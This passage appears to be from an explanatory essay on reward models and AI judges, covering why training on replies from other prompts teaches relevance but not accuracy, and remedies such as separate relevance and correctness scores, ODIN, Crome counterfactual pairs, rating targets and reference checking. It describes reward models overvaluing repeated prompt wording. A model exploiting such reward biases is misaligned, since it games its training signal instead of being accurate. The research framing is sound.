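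The extra pairs help here because the phrase fits any prompt, so it also appears in losing replies from other prompts. They would be less likely to help with a sentence that restates the actual question. In the extra pairs, a reply that repeats the prompt's words nearly always beats one that doesn't, so training on them could make a reward model overvalue that repetition even more. This would be easy to check by adding the restating sentence to replies known to be false and comparing how much each reward model's scores rise.

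### Getting a reward model to care about facts as well

Training on replies to other prompts doesn't make a reward model better at recognising errors. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, a reply written for the prompt always beats one written for another prompt, even if raters had rejected it. They assume the rejected reply is still acceptable because a language model wrote it for that prompt. The orbit reply would always beat the octopus reply. Two replies written for other prompts always tie, even if one is true and the other false. These rules make sense for teaching relevance, but accuracy never affects the result of an added pair.

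Scoring relevance and correctness separately would address this more directly, provided that the developer combines the scores sensibly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the orbit reply might get 1 for relevance and 0 for correctness, and the octopus reply the reverse. Averaging the scores gives both replies 0.5, and multiplying them gives both 0, while the tilted-axis reply gets 1 either way. Multiplication prevents a high score on one measure from offsetting a zero on the other, but it also rates the orbit reply no higher than the octopus reply. Treating an answer with a minor error that way would be too harsh.

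There is good evidence that separating out a feature helps when developers want to ignore it. ODIN trains a reward model with one output for quality and another for length, then uses only the quality output. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 33.5% to 48.3%, nearly as much as their own method. But relevance and correctness both matter, so developers can't discard either one. Separate outputs made little difference for NVIDIA, and they won't help much if the labels used to train them already mix relevance and correctness.

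Pairs of replies that differ in only one respect could provide cleaner labels. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes Crome, a method in which a language model rewrites replies to change chosen attributes, and reports that it produces more robust reward models than standard training does. A useful pair here would be two versions of the tilted-axis reply, one with a false detail. Both would be equally relevant, so the label would depend only on accuracy. However, the language model that writes the pairs has to know which version is true, so this method can't teach a reward model to catch errors that the language model would also miss.

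Another option is to use ratings as well as comparisons. If both replies to a prompt are bad, a comparison only shows which is better. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models in two sizes so that the average score for each prompt's replies also matched their average human rating. The top 30% of replies selected by the larger model were rated 0.12 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by a version without this target. The larger model was slightly worse at ranking replies to the same prompt, getting 75.3% of pairs right compared with 76.1%. The gain in ratings is small, and it depends on the raters having noticed what was wrong with the bad replies.

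For AI judges, written rules take less time and computing than other remedies, and they helped GPT-4 with LLMBar's near misses. Rules are less likely to help when the judge accepts a false statement as true. The judge then needs a source to check the statement against, such as a reference answer or a search engine, just as the reward model in Chandna and colleagues' rerun needed the full story. Checking every reply this way takes longer and uses more computing, so developers may want to reserve it for questions where a convincing wrong answer could do real harm.
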